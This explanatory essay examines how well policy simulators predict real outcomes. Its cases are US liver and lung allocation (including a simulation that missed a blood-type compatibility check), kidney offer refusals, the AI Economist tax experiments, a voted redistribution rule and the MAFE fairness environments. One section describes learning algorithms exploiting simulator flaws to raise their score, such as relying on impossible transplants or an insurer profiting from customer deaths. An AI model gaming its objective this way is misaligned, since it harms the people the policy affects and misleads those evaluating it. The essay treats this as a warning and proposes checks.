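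The programs use discrete-event simulation, which *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* describes as a standard tool in the field. Simulated time jumps from one event to the next, such as a candidate joining the waiting list, a patient's condition worsening or an organ becoming available. For each organ, the program ranks the candidates by the rule under test and goes down the list until one accepts. The simulated decision-makers do not learn, so a wrong forecast must come from chance, the simulated patients, the simulated behaviour of their doctors, or the code.

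### Livers for the sickest patients

A rule called Share 35 changed the order of liver offers in June 2013. Each candidate has a MELD score, which measures how severe their liver disease is. As *Effects of the Share 35 Rule on Waitlist and Liver Transplantation Outcomes* explains, a liver used to go first to local candidates, starting with the highest score, then to the wider region, and then to the whole country. A moderately ill local patient could get a liver before a dying patient elsewhere in the region. Under Share 35, everyone in the region with a score of at least 35 comes before local candidates with lower scores.

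Pyke, Schladt and colleagues (2015), in *Historical Comparison of Projected and Observed Liver Transplants*, simulated a year under each rule and compared the results with the actual years before and after the change:

| | Simulated, before | Simulated, after | Actual, before | Actual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livers recovered but not transplanted | 9.3% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Livers shared within a region | 28.6% | 33.5% | 20.4% | 31.8% |
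| Transplants per 100 patient-years, MELD 35 or more | 862 | 1,258 | 1,085 | 1,478 |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, MELD 35 or more | 105 | 100 | 157 | 143 |

(The transplant rates are so high because candidates this ill typically wait only weeks.)

All four figures moved in the direction the simulator predicted. It predicted an increase of 396 in the transplant rate, and the actual increase was 393. But the simulated death rate among the sickest candidates was about a third too low in both years, and it fell by 5 while the real rate fell by 14. Regional sharing rose by 11.4 percentage points in the real system and by 4.9 in the simulation, where it had started too high.

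The direction of change was easier to predict for some of these figures than for others. Share 35 gives the sickest candidates first claim on a region's livers, so a simulator that follows the rule will almost inevitably show them getting more transplants. The fall in wasted livers was harder to predict, because sending organs further could also have led to more refusals.

A later comparison, *Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2018), also found that the simulator predicted the direction of change correctly, but it underestimated the number of transplants and overestimated deaths on the waiting list. Since Pyke and colleagues found that the simulator underestimated the death rate among the sickest candidates, it probably overestimated deaths among the others. If so, it underestimated the difference in risk between the two groups, even though the errors partly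 cancelled out in the total.

Pyke and colleagues used the 2014 version of the simulator, which appeared after the rule took effect, so this was not quite a forecast. A comparison of two years also reflects anything else that changed between them, such as the number of donors.

Researchers often use the same simulator to choose between policies whose effects differ by much less than its known errors. For example, *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* compares maps for sharing livers, partly by how much the typical MELD score at transplant varies between areas. Patients in an area with a high typical score have to become sicker before they get a liver. In simulations of Share 35, replacing the existing 11 regions with one of the alternative maps reduced the variance in this score from 13.66 to 10.49. It also reduced deaths on the waiting list from about 1,456 a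 year to 1,420, a fall of 2.5 per cent.

An error in the simulator would bias this comparison only if it affected the two maps differently. Livers travelled 231 nautical miles on average under the rival map and 199 under the existing one. If real surgeons refuse distant livers more often than simulated surgeons do, the simulator will make the rival map in particular look better than it is.

### Lungs for patients with blood type O

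The lung simulator predicted the wrong direction of change in transplants for patients with blood type O. Since 9 March 2023, each lung candidate has had a single score that combines medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant, and several other factors, including blood type. Type O patients can take lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs are suitable for patients of every type, so the new score gave type O patients extra points. Simulations had indicated that these patients would receive more transplants, according to *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), a proposal from OPTN, the network that runs the national transplant system.

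Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in the network's six-month review, lung transplants for type O recipients had fallen by 7 per cent, from 646 to 601, while total lung transplants had risen by 11.2 per cent.

The cause was a missing step in the simulation. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the network, explains that the real system screens out candidates whose blood type is incompatible with the donor's, but the simulation did not. Suppose 100 pairs of lungs become available, 45 of them from type O donors, and half of all candidates have type O. If everyone has the same priority, a simulator without screening gives type O candidates about 50 pairs, including some they could not safely receive. With screening, they can compete only for the 45 pairs from type O donors and get about half of those, 22 or 23. They would need many extra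 points to catch up, but the faulty simulation would show no need for any.

A test with a known answer could have exposed this mistake, since no type O patient should receive lungs from a type A donor. Instead, the error was found in July, four months after the rule took effect. The network changed the points on 27 September, and type O transplants then increased. Reporting on the first three months of the correction, OPTN (2024) warned that changes in behaviour or clinical practice could still affect the results.

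*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) estimates what would have happened if the corrected score had applied from the start. Type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 81), and about five fewer of them would have died. The paper describes this as a shift of deaths away from type O candidates, so the figure of five is not an estimate of lives saved overall.

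### Offers that doctors turn down

A simulation that follows every allocation rule correctly can still send organs to the wrong people, because doctors and patients can refuse an offer. *simKAP* examines kidney allocation in Australia, where one scheme allocates kidneys nationally and another within each state. About 25 per cent of transplants from deceased donors go through the national scheme, but a simulation that used only the official rules put the figure at 45 per cent. Adding the decisions of doctors and patients brought the results closer to reality. If refused national offers accounted for the whole difference, doctors and patients would have to refuse 20 out of every 45, or 44 per cent.

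Builders usually simulate these decisions by estimating the chance of acceptance from past offers. But a new rule can change which offers people receive and how they respond. Suppose surgeons used to refuse 60 per cent of livers from more than 200 miles away, partly because they expected a local one soon. If a new rule sends more local livers elsewhere, waiting becomes riskier and surgeons may accept more of the distant ones. A simulator that still uses the old refusal rate will then predict too little sharing and too many wasted organs.

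The simulated patients can also be out of date. *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation* explains that the main American simulators draw their donors and candidates from past records, so they cannot represent new treatments or wider criteria for who may have a transplant. Researchers have attributed some inaccurate projections to rapid changes in the donor and candidate populations. The records also contain only people who reached the waiting list. If doctors refer fewer patients from one group, a simulator may predict that a new rule treats everyone on the list equally, but this prediction leaves out the patients who were never referred.

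*Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients* used a simulator to test whether giving some patients with blood type B extra priority for certain type A kidneys would help Black and Asian patients. It compared this change with the kidney allocation rules adopted in December 2014, but the simulator could use only the waiting list and organs from 2010.

The study averaged ten runs and reported the range of results, which it describes as "variability of the simulation modeling, not variability in actual organ allocations". The range can be narrow even when the forecast is badly wrong, because the runs can share the same error. For example, ten runs of the lung simulator would all have lacked the same blood-type check.

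### Taxing people instead of simulated workers

The organ simulators test rules that people have written. When an algorithm learns a policy inside a simulator, researchers can partly check the policy by trying it on volunteers. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues did this with income tax. In their simulated economy, workers earn money by gathering materials, trading and building houses. A planner sets the tax rates and redistributes the revenue. The workers learn alongside the planner, so they can change how they earn money when the rates change.

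One of the planner's goals was a high product of equality and productivity. Suppose one policy produces a total income of 1,000 and scores 0.5 out of 1 for equality, while another produces 800 and scores 0.65. The second policy is better by this measure, with a product of 520 rather than 500, despite its lower income. The main alternative to the planner was a formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates according to the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax.

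Zheng and colleagues then replaced the simulated workers with people who earned real money. They kept the layout of the world but simplified the controls and allowed for slower human reactions. Without further training, the learned tax schedule was competitive with the Saez tax on the balance between equality and productivity. It did better than the Saez tax on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

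The participants did not behave like the simulated workers. They often scored lower, partly because they reacted more slowly and made choices that were not in their own interest. The schedule still compared as well with its main alternative as it had in simulation. This is encouraging, because a policy that worked only when everyone responded perfectly would probably have failed this test.

The experiment replaced the simulated workers with people but kept the simulated economy, so it could not show what would happen if people could hide income, move abroad, or vote for lower taxes. A fairness researcher could run a similar test by having volunteers play loan applicants who decide whether to apply again after a refusal. This would check the simulation's rule for when applicants reapply, but not its assumption about how a default affects a borrower's life.

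A follow-up, *The AI Economist* (2021), compared the learned taxes with the Saez tax, the US federal tax schedule and no taxes in several simulated economies. The learned taxes achieved the highest social welfare in every economy. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, and each group of experiments covered 16,000 incomes. But all the incomes came from simulated workers in economies with the same basic rules, so they add no evidence about how real taxpayers would respond.

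### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Koster and colleagues, involved people at an earlier stage. It uses an investment game in which players start with different numbers of coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back. Before training an algorithm to design a redistribution rule, Koster and colleagues measured how much people contributed under three familiar rules.

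Suppose Ana has 10 coins and contributes 5, while Ben has 2 and contributes both. The fund grows by 60 per cent, from 7 coins to 11.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Ana gets back | Ben gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins contributed | 3.7 | 7.5 |

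Under the strict egalitarian rule, each coin that Ana contributes becomes 1.6 coins, but she gets back only 0.8. She would do better to keep the coin and still receive her share of Ben's contribution. In the experiment, contributions under this rule declined over the ten rounds of a game.

Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to imitate the recorded behaviour, then trained an algorithm to find a rule that these players would vote for. The rule it found reduced the initial inequality and penalised people who contributed only a small share of what they had. When new groups of people tried it alongside the alternatives, it won the majority vote.

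This test is stronger than matching the original games, because the players had never seen the new rule and could have responded to it differently from the simulated players. However, an unfair rule can still win a vote. In a group with one rich player and three poor ones, a rule that gives the rich player's returns to the other three could win three votes to one. The result also comes from a short game with small stakes, in which nobody can leave for a group with a different rule.

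### Results built into the formulas

Even without volunteers or real outcomes, a reader can check whether the simulator's formulas guarantee the result. In MAFE's education environment, Lazri and colleagues found that unlimited diversity incentives for the employer raised the average "utility" of workers from disadvantaged groups. This utility measures how much the workers are worth to the employer, not how well off they are. The formula is

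utility = α₀ + α₁(salary + incentive) − α₂ × salary²,

where α₁ is positive. Because the formula adds the incentive to the utility, a larger incentive raises the utility even if nothing else changes. The experiment could have failed only if something else had outweighed this, or if the code had a mistake.

Under the formula as printed, a profit-seeking employer also has no reason to pass on the money. The most profitable salary is α₁/(2α₂), which does not depend on the incentive. With the published values α₀ = 0.1 and α₁ = 1.2, and with α₂ set to 1 for illustration, that salary is 0.6 on the simulator's scale, and the worker's utility to the employer is 0.46. An incentive of 0.2 raises the utility to 0.70, but the most profitable salary is still 0.6.

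When MAFE's decision-makers learned together, salaries rose later in training, which Lazri and colleagues attribute partly to the incentives. The real reason may be the decision-makers' shared score, which rewards higher average salaries and smaller gaps between groups. An employer that cared only about profit could keep the whole incentive without raising salaries. A study that used this environment to recommend such incentives would therefore be relying on the fairness goal that the builders gave the simulated employer.

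MAFE's enlarged starting disparities can similarly make an algorithm appear more useful, simply because it has more inequality to remove.

### Policies that exploit a mistake

A learning algorithm makes flaws in the formulas more serious because it searches for anything that raises its score. If an algorithm had set the priority points in the faulty lung simulation, it could have learned to give very few points to type O patients, since the simulation would still have found them lungs from incompatible donors. An algorithm that was better at optimising the score would have relied more on these impossible transplants.

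MAFE's health environment may have a flaw of this kind. It replaces people who die by returning them to the population, so that the population doesn't shrink. If they return healthy, as everyone is at the start of an episode, then when a seriously ill customer dies, the insurer stops paying that customer's hospital bills and gains a new healthy customer. The published score penalizes every decision-maker for deaths. But a user who rewarded the insurer only for profit, to make it more realistic, would remove this protection and might find that the insurer earns more when its sickest customers die.

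An unusually high score is therefore a reason to look at the decisions that produced it. A builder can read the histories of a few simulated people, remove the rule that seems responsible and retrain the policy. If most of the gain disappears, it depended on that rule, and the builder needs evidence that the rule is accurate before treating the policy as an improvement.

### Why MAFE's insurer charges the maximum

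Good coordination can be hard to tell from a side effect of a formula, as with the insurer in MAFE's health environment. Lazri and colleagues say insurance stayed affordable at premiums close to the $1,000 limit because of the planner's subsidies, but the formula for whether people buy insurance suggests another reason the premiums were so high.

The paper gives the probability that a person accepts an offer as

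1 − e^(family income / (premium × family size)).

For a member of a family of four with an income of $40,000 and a premium of $1,000, the exponent is 40,000/(1,000 × 4) = 10. The result is 1 − e¹⁰, or about −22,000, which cannot be a probability. A minus sign before the exponent would change the result to 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 0.99995, and make people less likely to accept as the premium rises.

That is still implausible for a monthly premium. The premium would cost the family $12,000 a year, or 30 per cent of its income, yet practically everyone in this position would accept it. At $10,000 a month, three times what the family earns, the chance of acceptance would still be 63 per cent.

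The likely reason is a mismatch of units. The formula divides total family income, which is normally yearly, by a monthly premium. If the software first converts income to a monthly figure, the chance of accepting the $1,000 premium falls to 57 per cent. The table shows both versions, with the minus sign included. Expected revenue is the premium multiplied by the chance that the person accepts it.

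| Monthly premium | Chance of acceptance, yearly income | Expected revenue | Chance of acceptance, monthly income | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | Almost 100% | $250 | 96% | $241 |
| $500 | Almost 100% | $500 | 81% | $406 |
| $1,000 | 99.995% | $1,000 | 57% | $565 |
| $2,000 (above the limit) | 99.3% | $1,987 | 34% | $682 |

In both versions, the insurer earns more by charging more. This is true at every income. If k is the income per family member and h is the premium, the expected revenue is

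h(1 − e^(−k/h)).

Revenue changes with the premium at a rate of 1 − (1 + u)e⁻ᵘ, where u = k/h. This rate is always positive, because eᵘ > 1 + u whenever u > 0. Raising the premium therefore never drives away enough customers to reduce revenue, so only the $1,000 limit stops the insurer from charging more.

Hospital costs do not change this conclusion if each customer costs the insurer the same amount on average. A higher premium raises revenue and leaves the insurer paying for fewer customers' treatment. An insurer rewarded for profit would therefore raise its premium towards the limit even without subsidies.

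The subsidies may still matter, because the shared score also rewards a high rate of insurance. The planner divides each region's subsidy in inverse proportion to income. If a region had only two residents, with incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 per family member, the poorer resident would receive 80 per cent of the money. With monthly income in the formula, a $500 subsidy would raise the example person's chance of accepting a $1,000 premium from 57 to 81 per cent. That would support Lazri and colleagues' explanation of how coverage stayed high. With yearly income, the same subsidy would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and only very poor people would need help.

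Lazri and colleagues' account and the demand formula therefore answer different questions. Subsidies could explain why high premiums did little damage to the rest of the score, while the formula explains why the insurer gained from them. Three further experiments would show how much each contributed:

- **Remove the subsidies and retrain.** If premiums stay near $1,000, the insurer does not need subsidies to charge that much.
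- **Raise the limit to $5,000.** If premiums rise with it, the limit was holding them down and affordability was not.
- **Change the demand formula.** One alternative is 1 − e^(−(k/h)²), under which people refuse expensive insurance more readily.

When the alternative formula uses monthly income, the example person has a 72 per cent chance of accepting a premium of $743 and a 50 per cent chance of accepting one of $1,000. The expected revenue is $532 at the lower price and $501 at the higher one. If hospital costs are ignored, $743 is the most profitable price for this person. A small change to an assumed formula can therefore turn an insurer that always wants to charge more into one that stops well below the limit.

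Neither formula is based on data about what people buy. Records of how many families enrolled at different prices would be a better basis. Without such data, the learned premium is mainly evidence about the demand formula and does not show that subsidies make high premiums acceptable in a real health system.

### Wording a claim about a simulated policy

*Environments*, a project page for Google's simulation software ML-fairness-gym, describes its simulators as stylised toy examples and states that good performance in them "should not be considered in any way sufficient for certifying performance" in the real world. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* answers "Yes and no" to whether its results apply to the real world. It recommends using the simulators to find patterns that researchers can then look for in real systems, alongside real data and field tests. The project also rules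 out leaderboards, because different notions of fairness and success are hard to compare.

A careful claim names the setting in which the result holds and goes no further than the comparison that the researchers made:

| Too strong | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| The liver simulator accurately predicted the effects of Share 35. | It predicted the direction of the main changes, but only about a third of the fall in the death rate among the sickest candidates. |
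| The learned tax policy is better than the Saez tax. | With paid participants in a simulated economy, it was competitive on equality and productivity and better on a measure that favours people with low incomes. |
| People prefer redistribution designed by AI. | In an investment game, a rule designed by AI won a majority vote against familiar alternatives. |
| Subsidies allow insurers to charge high premiums without harming patients. | In MAFE, an insurer trained on a score that includes profit charges close to the limit, and the assumed demand formula gives it a reason to do so. |

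Research on the AI Economist uses both kinds of wording. The 2021 paper on taxes states that its experiments "validate that AI-driven policy design is effective", though they support this only for simulated economies. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applies the method to pandemic policy, calls its work a proof of concept. It notes that the simulation leaves out many aspects of the real world, and it does not endorse using the learned policies for policymaking.
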